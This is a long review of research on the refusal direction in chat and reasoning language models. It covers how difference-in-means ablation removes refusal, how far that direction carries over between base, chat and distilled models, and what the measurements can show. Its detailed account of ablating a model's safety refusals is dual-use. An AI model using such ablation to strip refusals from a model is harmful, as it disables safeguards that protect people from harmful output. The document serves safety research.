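# Persistence of the refusal direction from base models through reasoning training

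## What a refusal direction is and how it is compared between models

Developers train chat models such as Llama and Qwen to refuse some requests, so a model will normally decline to explain how to rob a bank. Since 2024, researchers have known that in many models this behaviour depends heavily on the refusal direction, a single measurable pattern in the network's internal activity. Many developers go on to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some of the resulting reasoning models comply with requests that a chat model would refuse.

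When a model learns to chat and then to reason, the later training might keep the earlier machinery for refusing in use, replace it, or leave it in place with no effect on the answer. The same question arises for any disposition that training seems to remove. If training only suppresses a disposition, a small further change may bring it back, which is welcome for refusal but unwelcome for a harmful habit that developers thought they had trained away.

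### Activations, ablation and addition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each activation is identified by its layer and token position, so any claim about a refusal direction applies to particular layers and positions.

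Chat models wrap each request in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. Much of what follows depends on two positions near the end of the prompt. The first is the last token of the request, where the model has processed the whole request. The second is the last token of the template, where the model computes the first token of its reply.

The standard recipe for finding a refusal direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activation *h* at one layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other:

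*r* = (mean of *h* over harmful requests) − (mean of *h* over harmless requests)

Dividing *r* by its own length gives a unit vector, *r̂*, which keeps the direction and drops the size. Ablation removes from an activation whatever part of it lies along that direction:

*h′* = *h* − (*r̂* · *h*) *r̂*

Addition pushes the activation along the direction, with a number *α* setting how hard:

*h′* = *h* + *α r*

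An example with two numbers per activation shows what ablation and addition do. Suppose the harmless requests average (1, 2) and the harmful ones (4, 6). Then *r* = (3, 4), its length is 5, and *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with activation (5, 5) has a component along *r̂* of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so ablation gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A harmless request at (2, 1) has a component of 2, and ablation also sends it to (0.8, −0.6). The two activations differed only along *r*, so ablation makes them identical. Addition with *α* = 1 turns the harmless (2, 1) into (5, 5), the harmful request's original activation. Real activations also differ along thousands of other axes, and ablation does not change those differences.

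Researchers usually compare directions from two checkpoints by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the direction were (3, 4) in the earlier checkpoint and (4, 3) in the later one, the cosine would be 24/25, or 0.96. The comparison makes sense only because the later checkpoint was trained from the earlier one, or both were trained from a common ancestor, so they share a coordinate system. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 is far above chance, though the two directions are still far from identical.

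The other kind of comparison is to apply a direction from one model to another and see how the second model's behaviour changes. Forward transfer uses a direction found in an earlier checkpoint to change the behaviour of a later one, and backward transfer does the reverse.

### One direction, or several

All of this work builds on a result from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed a difference in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every template token, which gave many candidate vectors. They used a small validation set to choose the one that best stopped refusal when ablated and best caused it when added, while changing little else.

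The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. Ablating the chosen direction at all layers and positions sharply reduced refusal rates. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Ablation barely changed most models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) supports the core result, reporting that the same ablation reduced refusal from 0.92–0.99 to 0.02–0.06, while ablating a random direction changed nothing.

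Arditi and colleagues called their finding an existence proof. They said the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might equally represent "harm" or "danger". Their result shows that one direction works but doesn't rule out others, which later researchers looked for.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which any combination of the basis vectors with non-negative weights controls refusal. They also found that ablating one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, because the network's non-linear steps mix them. They still found several directions that affect refusal when they required that ablating one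 leave the others' expression unchanged at every layer. The effect of each new direction shrank as they added more, so the number of such directions may be limited.

The refusal direction also varies with the reason for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model cannot answer. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79, so they overlap substantially but are not identical. A researcher who compares checkpoints by measuring one direction before and after training may therefore be tracking only one of several refusal directions.

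### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

If a chat model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, the difference-in-means vector could track either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused.

At the last token of the request, the representations of accepted harmful requests clustered with those of other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests clustered with other harmless ones. At the last token of the template, both clustered by whether the model had accepted or refused, so accepted harmful requests fell among the accepted requests, most of which were harmless. Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harmfulness direction from the request's last token. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was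 only around 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When the prompt asked for help baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous, while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

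That last result is weaker than it looks, because "No" is also a word used to refuse. A commenter on the authors' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, raised roughly this point, and the authors replied that the direction may work shallowly, by bringing out refusal tokens. The harmful requests are stronger evidence. For these, the unsteered model says "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. A direction that represented harm should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly". So the experiment does separate harmfulness from refusal, though "refusal" here may be closer to producing words of refusal than to deciding to refuse.

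### Four things "the direction persists" can mean

When someone reports that a refusal direction survives later training, they may mean that a probe can still read it from the activations, that its cosine similarity between checkpoints is high, that adding it still produces refusal, or that ablating it still stops refusal. None of these results guarantees the others.

A toy example shows why adding and ablating a signal can give different results. Suppose a model refuses when either of two internal signals is on. Adding one signal causes refusal, but ablating it does not stop refusal, because the other signal still triggers it. If the model instead refuses only when both signals are on, ablating one stops refusal, but adding one to a harmless request does not cause it.

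*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports something much like the either-or case. The paper measures 11 directions, one for each kind of refusal in its data, such as hate speech, unanswerable questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma-2-9B, on a test set built so that the unsteered model refused half the prompts, adding any one direction raised refusal to 92% or more on both harmful and harmless prompts. Ablating any one undid at most 14% of the model's refusals of prompts it should refuse, whereas ablating a direction averaged over all the categories undid 81%. The pattern is clearest in Gemma; in Qwen-7B-Chat, ablating a single direction undid between 1% and 74%, depending on the direction.

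A probe's ability to read a property from a model is even weaker evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the standard reasons: the probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, and later layers may never use what the probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests the second possibility directly. Ablating features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, while ablating features the probe and the model shared flipped the model's output far more often.

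The largest demonstration on refusal is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data into 138 versions, 84 of which complied with noticeably more harmful requests. Cao and colleagues fitted probes for harmfulness on the original models and applied them unchanged to every version. At the last token of the request, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in all 138 versions, including a Ministral-8B version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the gap between the two classes shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the other versions. This is the split that Zhao and colleagues described, seen here under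 training, in which recognition of harm stays while the signal nearest the answer fades. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Their near-perfect scores are partly due to the harmful and harmless requests coming from different datasets, and the probe was weaker on unfamiliar sources even in the original models.

Cosine similarity seems the most direct way to compare refusal directions between models, but it may be the easiest measure to read too much into. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tracked cosine similarity, behaviour and ablation together. They fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks in a row. Some runs used the tasks alone. Others mixed in 500 stored examples, mostly harmful requests with refusals, and trained the model either on the stored replies or to match the starting model's output scores on them. The table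 gives averages over three task orders.

| Model and training | Cosine with starting direction | Compliance with harmful requests | Share of refusals that ablation removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, starting chat model | 1.00 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Tasks only | 0.74 | 69.6% | none (refusals rose) |
| Tasks and stored refusals | 0.72 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Tasks and output matching | 0.98 | 46.7% | 32% |
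| Llama-3-8B, starting chat model | 1.00 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.89 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Tasks and stored refusals | 0.83 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Tasks and output matching | 0.99 | 4.9% | 71% |

In Mistral, two runs rotated the direction by almost the same amount, but one then complied with 70% of harmful requests and the other with 1%. The run that kept the direction nearly intact also kept the starting model's poor behavior. After training on stored refusals, Llama refused every harmful prompt in the ablation test, but removing the direction measured in the trained model eliminated only 6% of those refusals.

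Refusal in that Llama model may no longer depend on a single direction, or the direction may have moved. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured it at the same layer and token position in every checkpoint, so they would have missed a direction that had shifted to another layer. The ablation test used 60 prompts, so small differences in the last column mean little, but the difference between 6% and 71% is large.

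Cosines are also noisy. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) re-estimated refusal directions on resampled prompts and found that the estimates mostly had cosines above 0.9 with each other, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B after chat training. In those layers, a cosine of 0.75 between two checkpoints could be entirely measurement error. A low cosine also does not show that a direction has lost its effect, since Wollschläger and colleagues found directions exactly perpendicular to the difference in means that also control refusal. Of the four tests, ablation comes closest to measuring whether the model still relies on a direction, but it can miss a backup path.

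### Training stages and the reasoning models

After pretraining, a base model can do little more than continue text. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example replies, including refusals. Preference tuning often follows. Its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred reply more likely than the other. The last stage for many reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model generates attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores them, and training reinforces whatever led to correct results. A mathematics checker scores only whether answers are correct, so the reward itself does nothing to preserve refusals. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models from each of these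 stages, so researchers can follow a direction through the whole sequence.

Many small reasoning models skip most of the sequence and learn by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on text that a stronger model wrote. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes the training of four of the five models in the table below. The fifth, s1.1-7B, is the subject of *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025).

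| Model | Started from | Distilled | Reinforcement learning | Explicit safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Yes, from DeepSeek-R1 | No | None documented |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes, from DeepSeek-R1 | No | None documented |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B base model | Yes, from Qwen3-235B-A22B | No | None described |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Unreleased base model | No | Yes | Yes, it learns to reason over written safety policies |
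| s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | Yes, from DeepSeek-R1 | None in the reasoning stage | None in the reasoning stage |

Safety training can affect a distilled model indirectly, through its teacher's outputs. DeepSeek-R1 went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward, based on 106,000 prompts that annotators had labeled safe or unsafe, and its distilled models were trained on about 800,000 samples of its output.

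Reasoning models also complicate the choice of token position. The last template token comes directly before the answer in a chat model, but in a reasoning model hundreds or thousands of thinking tokens separate them. A refusal signal present at the end of the prompt can be gone by the time the answer starts. In some models it drops abruptly at the end of the thinking, a pattern called the refusal cliff.

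What a comparison can show depends on the model each reasoning model was trained from, listed in the "Started from" column. s1.1-7B descends from a chat model, so the refusal directions of the two can be compared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was never a chat model, but it shares a base model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If these two have similar refusal directions, the similarity may come from that base model. This explanation requires base models to have a refusal direction, a question Arditi and colleagues addressed in an appendix.

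## Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1: refusal before chat training

Arditi and colleagues regarded refusal as a behaviour that models acquire only in fine-tuning, but in Appendix J of their paper they tested whether the refusal direction is also new. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each chat model and its base model, and measured how closely the activations aligned with the refusal direction they had already found in the chat model. The base models, much like the chat models, showed high similarity on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones. They interpreted this to mean that the base model already has this representation and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

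The plot alone shows that the direction is readable before chat training, but not whether the base model uses it for anything. A base model has to predict text about poison and fraud as well as text about cooking, so its activations will differ between the two whether or not it ever refuses. The chat model's direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the chat model's weights started out as the base model's. High similarity in the base model could therefore mean only that it represents harm, or even just subject matter, along roughly the same axis. To test whether a base model uses the direction, researchers need to add and ablate it in a base model that sometimes refuses.

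### Base models that already refuse

Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda did this in September 2024 with three pairs of base and chat models. They paired Alibaba's very small Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Google's Gemma 2 9B with their official chat versions. They paired Meta's LLaMA 1 7B with Vicuna 7B v1.1, which outside researchers made by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations users had shared from ChatGPT.

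The researchers gave every model 100 harmful requests from a public test set called JailbreakBench and always took the most probable next token, so each model had one fixed reply per request. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This score is crude because it misses refusals worded differently, which are more likely from a base model, and it counts any reply that opens with a stock phrase, even if the reply isn't a refusal. The researchers also read the replies as a check.

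On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. The low rate on harmless requests suggests that the base models were responding to the harmful content, because a model that rambled or tended to open sentences with "I cannot" would have done so on harmless requests too. With 100 requests per model, the sampling error on a rate near one half is about five percentage points, far too small to explain the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

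A table in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed an earlier sign of the same behaviour, and Kissane and colleagues credited the paper in a later edit. On 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful output 68.6% of the time and the Gemma-7B base model 85.4%. The remaining 31% and 15% are closer to upper limits on how often the two models refused, because garbled or off-topic replies are also harmless.

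Kissane and colleagues then computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, once in each base model and once in its chat model, and applied both vectors to the base model. Adding either vector, with a tunable multiplier, raised the base models' refusal of harmful requests above 88%, and also made them refuse everyday requests from a harmless instruction set. The wording of the replies almost always differed slightly between the two vectors. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating either direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals.

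Backward transfer applies the chat model's direction to the base model, which has had no chat training, so whatever turns the added vector into a refusal must come from pretraining. Ablation gives stronger evidence of a refusal mechanism than addition does. It removed refusals that the base models gave without any steering, so Qwen and Gemma were already relying on this direction or on something that overlaps with it heavily. The addition result is easier to explain in other ways, because a vector that only made "I" and "cannot" more likely as next words would also produce refusals, without any mechanism for refusing. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training strengthens a mechanism these models learned in pretraining, and the evidence is good for backward transfer in these two models.

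### LLaMA 1 and Vicuna

LLaMA 1 does not fit this account. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but it tended to give short, blunt statements, while Vicuna explained at length why the request was wrong. Adding either model's direction to the base model made it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. But the refusals produced by the base model's own direction were often what Kissane and colleagues called "incompetent refusals", in which the model declined because it did not understand the request or could not carry it out.

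The LLaMA 1 base model kept refusing at about the same rate when either its own refusal direction or Vicuna's was ablated. In Vicuna, a chat model trained from LLaMA 1, ablating Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not. So Vicuna depended on a direction that its base model did not seem to depend on. Kissane and colleagues wrote that such models "almost seem to be lobotomized by fine-tuning".

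One explanation is that not knowing how to do something and recognising a crime can each trigger a refusal in the base model, so ablating one signal leaves the other in place. Son and colleagues found partly separate directions for these two kinds of refusal, which fits this explanation. A difference in means over 32 pairs would combine all the average differences between the two sets of prompts, and in LLaMA 1 the resulting direction may have captured inability more than harm. Kissane and colleagues similarly suggested that successful ablation might require finding an incompetent-refusal direction from different data.

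The authors also raised the possibility that ablation failed because LLaMA 1 is an older and weaker model. Its replies often made little sense, and sometimes it just repeated the instruction. A model that follows instructions this poorly may not have a clear direction for anything to do with requests, in which case the failed ablation may reflect its general ability more than anything about refusal. The study included only one such model, so there is no way to tell whether this explanation is right.

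### Putting the base model's direction into the chat model

The Qwen and Gemma experiments applied the chat model's refusal direction to the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) did the reverse with the same two model pairs, applying the base model's refusal direction to the chat model. The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find each direction and 100 of each kind to test it. The table shows how often the chat model refused.

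| Chat model and test | No intervention | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablation on harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ablation on harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, addition on harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, addition on harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The paper concludes that neither base direction transfers successfully, consistent with its main result on Llama 3.1. That seems right for Gemma but is hard to reconcile with the ablation figures for Qwen. Removing the base model's direction cut the Qwen chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as removing the chat model's own direction did. The chat model evidently still relies on a mechanism very close to the base model's. This is the stronger evidence that chat training reused the mechanism, because it shows what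 the chat model depends on.

The weak addition results may simply reflect the lengths of the vectors. The researchers added each direction without rescaling it, whereas Kissane and colleagues could adjust how strongly they added theirs. If a base model separates harmful from harmless requests less sharply than its chat model does, its difference-in-means vector will be shorter and have less effect when added. Vector length cannot explain the ablation result in Gemma, because ablation depends only on a vector's direction. Mismatched layers cannot explain the results either, because both directions in each pair came from the same layer and token position.

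In Gemma, ablating the chat direction removes the base model's refusals, but ablating the base direction barely reduces the chat model's. The angle between the two vectors cannot explain this difference by itself, because its effect is the same both ways. If two unit vectors have cosine *c*, ablating either one leaves a fraction 1 − *c*² of a signal that lies along the other, so at *c* = 0.7 about half of the signal survives in both cases. The published figures fit two explanations. The first is that signal strength may matter. A chat model that refuses 98% of harmful requests probably has a stronger signal than it needs, so half of it might still be enough for a refusal, while half of the base model's weaker signal might not be. The second is that chat training may have given Gemma an additional route to refusal that the base direction does not cover.

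### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

One objection to these findings is that the base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot replies in their pretraining data. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when people were already posting its replies, including refusals, online. A model that learned to predict such text would learn to predict refusals in roughly a chatbot's wording. Kissane and colleagues noticed that many of the Qwen and Gemma refusals did read like a chat model's.

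Readers of their write-up raised further points about the pretraining data. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, the next generation, describes using earlier Qwen models to write synthetic pretraining data. It also describes mixing "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining, "similar to previous Qwen models". If those previous models include Qwen 1.5, its base model had already seen examples of instructions being followed, and perhaps refused. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe utterances. One reader argued that such a filter could make a model more likely to refuse by removing examples in which somebody answers a harmful request.

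Kissane and colleagues had included LLaMA 1 for this reason. Meta collected all of the model's web text before November 2022, and the other sources, such as books and code, were unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests. When a reader asked for a test on Pythia, a family of base models with a public training set, the team found that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests. The reader who had proposed the filtering explanation withdrew it because of the LLaMA 1 result, but still thought that filtering and ChatGPT text probably explained much of the polish of newer models' refusals.

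Later base models do not refuse more than LLaMA 1 did, although they might be expected to if chatbot text were the main cause of refusal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports that the Llama-3.1-8B base model refuses 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and OLMo 2's base model also refuses little. These figures come from different prompts and test requests, so the comparison is loose, but it does not suggest that refusal grew steadily as more chatbot text reached the web.

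To explain how a model could learn to refuse without chatbot text in its training data, one author later guessed that sentences of the form "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how to" are extremely common online. That would fit LLaMA 1's many incompetent refusals. It would also mean that the pretrained behaviour is partly a general tendency to decline, which appears more often when the request is strange or criminal.

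The contamination objection therefore fails against the claim that base models can refuse without having seen ChatGPT's output, but it still largely holds against the claim that chat training reuses the base model's mechanism. The evidence for reuse comes from Qwen and Gemma, whose pretraining data may well have contained chatbot-style refusals. The only uncontaminated model with a full set of steering tests is LLaMA 1, where the mechanism did not carry over. LLaMA 1 differs from the other two in age, ability and training data, so the experiment can't show which of these matters. Testing a modern, capable base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would settle the question.

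Some developers have since put refusals into pretraining on purpose, which makes base and chat models harder to distinguish. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset built by having a language model rewrite web pages that scored as significantly harmful into dialogues where a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a related method that adds passages of safety reflection to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, the ordinary base model produced harmful output in 9.89% of jailbreak tests, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions trained with reflections. The tests measured harmful output rather than refusal, but they show that pretraining text can directly change a base model's safety behaviour. A refusal direction in the base checkpoint of a model like these would be unsurprising, and would be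 weak evidence of what a model learns from ordinary web text.

### How the prompt changes the refusal rate

A base model continues whatever document it seems to be in, so its refusal rate depends on how the researcher sets up the request. Pythia 12B is the clearest case. With plain labels for the user and the assistant, it refused 13% of harmful requests. When Kissane and colleagues added Vicuna's system prompt, which introduces a conversation between a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused 100%. Many of these were incompetent refusals, and the team gave no refusal rate for harmless requests under that prompt. Pythia may have refused everything, in which case the 100% would show how easily a prompt can produce refusal wording, but would not be evidence that the model recognised harm.

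The main experiment involved similar choices. Qwen's base model worked with the official chat template unchanged, which surprised the team and which sceptics could take as another sign of instruction data in its pretraining. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense in its official template, so the researchers added colons and changed the label on the model's turn from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they left out the Vicuna system prompt because they did not want its description of a polite assistant to influence the base model. These decisions are all reasonable, but each could have changed the refusal rate, and the team warned against relying heavily on the exact figures.

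The label "assistant" may partly explain why base models refuse. One reader remarked that a base model would presumably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some evidence on what the label evokes. The researchers took a direction associated with the default assistant character in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the corresponding base models, and had those models complete sentences describing themselves. The completions moved towards helpful kinds of people and traits such as friendliness and kindness. The researchers think the chat model's assistant comes mainly from helpful, harmless human characters in the pretraining text, and that later training adds associations such as being an AI. They measured self-descriptions, so the link to refusal is an inference, but such a character would be likely to refuse to help with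 a crime.

Much of the effect of a prompt probably runs through the first few words of the reply. The chance that a model produces an opening *c* and then a continuation *y*, given a prompt *x*, is a product of two terms:

*p*(*c*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*c* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

A template can greatly change how often a base model opens with an apology without changing how often those replies go on to refuse. For example, if a model opens with an apology 15% of the time and 95% of those replies go on to refuse, about 14% of all replies are refusals that open with an apology. If a different template raises the rate of apologetic openings to 90%, that share rises to about 86%, with the same weights and the same request.

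Even before any chat training, models do seem likely to continue a refusal once it has begun. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a refusal, the Llama-2-7B base model's rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma-7B's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. They point out that continuing a refusal is a natural pattern in language, which a model should learn in pretraining. They also compared the base and chat models' next-word predictions on harmful answers and found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens. So a good part of the effect of chat training could be to make models much more likely to begin a refusal. This would help to explain why one direction has such a large effect in base models, since changing only the opening is enough to change the whole reply.

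Prompt format can also change the measured direction, because researchers often measure it at the last token of the template. The base and chat versions of Gemma got different templates in both sets of experiments, so some of the difference between their directions may come from the prompts rather than the training. The same confound applies to the failed forward transfer in Gemma. Running the chat model on the base model's template would be enough to test this.

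Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied how the first tokens of a reply steer what follows in Olmo-3-7B, a newer base model whose training data are public. In a safety case study, they found that different openings lead the model into distinct patterns of refusing and complying, and that these patterns correspond to different types of pretraining text. For mathematical reasoning, they showed that the link to the training data is causal by replacing one common opening word with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of pretraining and retraining the model. On a standard mathematics test, accuracy for replies that began with "chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. Refusal has so far only been shown to correspond to particular kinds of text, but researchers could test for a causal link in the same way, by removing the refusing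 dialogues from the data, retraining, and checking whether the base model still forms a refusal direction.

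## Llama 3.1 and its distilled reasoning version: directions moved from one model to another

Ablating the base model's refusal direction stopped most of the Qwen chat model's refusals but hardly any of the Gemma chat model's. Both tests come from the appendix of *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, by Hongzhe Du, Weikai Li and colleagues. The paper's main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B. Llama has an advantage over the other two because DeepSeek distilled a reasoning model from the same base weights, so a researcher can test a direction from the base model in both a chat model and a reasoning model.

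Du, Li and colleagues compared the Llama base model with two chat models trained from it: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Llama Instruct) and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT (Tulu SFT), which the Allen Institute for AI made by supervised fine-tuning alone. A direction for truthfulness carried over from the base model to the chat models almost intact, but the refusal direction mostly did not.

### Truthfulness carries over

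The truthfulness direction *t* is also a difference in means, computed from true and false statements instead of harmful and harmless requests. The statements are simple, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The researchers read the activations at the last token in layer 12.

They first used *t* as a probe, which turns an activation *h* into a probability that the statement is true:

*p*(true) = σ(*t* · *h*)

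Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On Llama Instruct's activations, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than Llama Instruct's own probe, depending on the test set. On statements about the locations of cities, the base model's probe was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for Llama Instruct's own.

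They then used *t* for steering. Each prompt gave four solved examples and asked whether a final statement was TRUE or FALSE, and the researchers added or subtracted *t* to flip the answer. For false statements, let *D* be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, and *D′* the same quantity after steering. The score is the share of the possible change that steering achieved:

effect = (*D′* − *D*) / (1 − *D*)

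For example, if *D* rises from −0.8 to 0.6, the effect is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78. Llama Instruct's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88 across the six test sets, and the base model's direction scored within 0.04 of that on each set.

In a test of stored facts, the researchers copied activations from one model into another while the second model judged a statement. Copies from the base model almost always worked in the chat models, but copies from the chat models often failed in the base model. Chat training seems to have left the old representations of facts usable and added new ones that don't work in the base model.

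### Refusal mostly does not

For refusal, the team used the same procedure as for Qwen and Gemma and kept the most effective candidate direction for each model. The table gives the share of prompts refused. A reply counted as a refusal if it had a stock refusal phrase at the start.

| Model and test | No intervention | Own direction | Tulu SFT's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
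| Base, ablation on harmful prompts | 0.21 | 0.17 | not tested | (own) |
| Tulu SFT, ablation on harmful prompts | 0.99 | 0.79 | (own) | 0.99 |
| Llama Instruct, ablation on harmful prompts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Base, addition on harmless prompts | 0.01 | 0.59 | not tested | (own) |
| Tulu SFT, addition on harmless prompts | 0.01 | 1.00 | (own) | 0.85 |
| Llama Instruct, addition on harmless prompts | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

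Llama Instruct's own direction controls its refusal almost completely, while the base model's direction has almost no effect on it in either test. The base direction has very low cosine similarity with both chat models' directions. Du, Li and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that forward transfer is limited.

The base model's result makes this less convincing. Ablating the base direction in the base model reduced refusals from 21 prompts to 17, a difference that could easily be chance. If a vector does not stop refusals in the model it came from, its failure in a later model is weak evidence about whether that model inherited the earlier one's way of refusing. The failed transfer may therefore partly reflect a poor estimate of the direction. This explanation fits Llama better than Gemma, since Kissane and colleagues found that ablating Gemma's base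 direction removed nearly all of its base model's refusals.

A poor estimate in Llama has two likely causes. Only about a fifth of harmful prompts were refused, so there was little refusal to ablate when the researchers chose the best candidate. The chosen vector also came from a different place in the prompt. All three models' vectors come from layer 11, but Llama Instruct's is from the last token of its template and the base model's is from the fourth token from the end. The base model's prompt ended with a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon, so its vector probably comes from the last token of the request.

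Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness rather than refusal at the end of the request, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2. The low cosine between the Llama 3.1 base direction and the Llama Instruct direction may therefore come partly from comparing two token positions, which would make it weaker evidence about training. Measuring Llama Instruct's direction at the end of the request as well would be enough to check this, without training any model.

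The truthfulness experiments avoided this problem because the researchers gave every model the same plain statements and used the same layer and position throughout. They also tested something the base model does well, with clear examples in the prompt. The contrast between truthfulness and refusal is probably real, but the truthfulness comparison was fairer to the base model.

### What the Tulu model adds

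Du, Li and colleagues describe their SFT models as an intermediate stage between the base model and the fully trained chat model. That is true of the type of training but not of these weights, because Meta did not build Llama Instruct from Tulu SFT. Different organisations trained the two models from the same base model.

Ablating Tulu SFT's direction cut Llama Instruct's refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made Llama Instruct refuse 98% of harmless prompts. Two separate training efforts had therefore produced heavily overlapping directions. The simplest explanation is that both built on something already in the base model that the direction measured there did not capture. The refusal examples in the two training sets may also have been similar enough to produce the overlap, which the experiment cannot rule out.

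Ablating Tulu SFT's own direction still left 79% refusals, although the same direction worked much better in Llama Instruct. Adding the base direction made Tulu SFT refuse 85% of harmless prompts, a higher rate than in the base model itself. Refusal would be expected to be this easy to trigger and hard to remove if any of several signals can cause it. If Tulu SFT works this way, the failure to ablate its refusals with the base direction is uninformative, because no single direction would have done much better.

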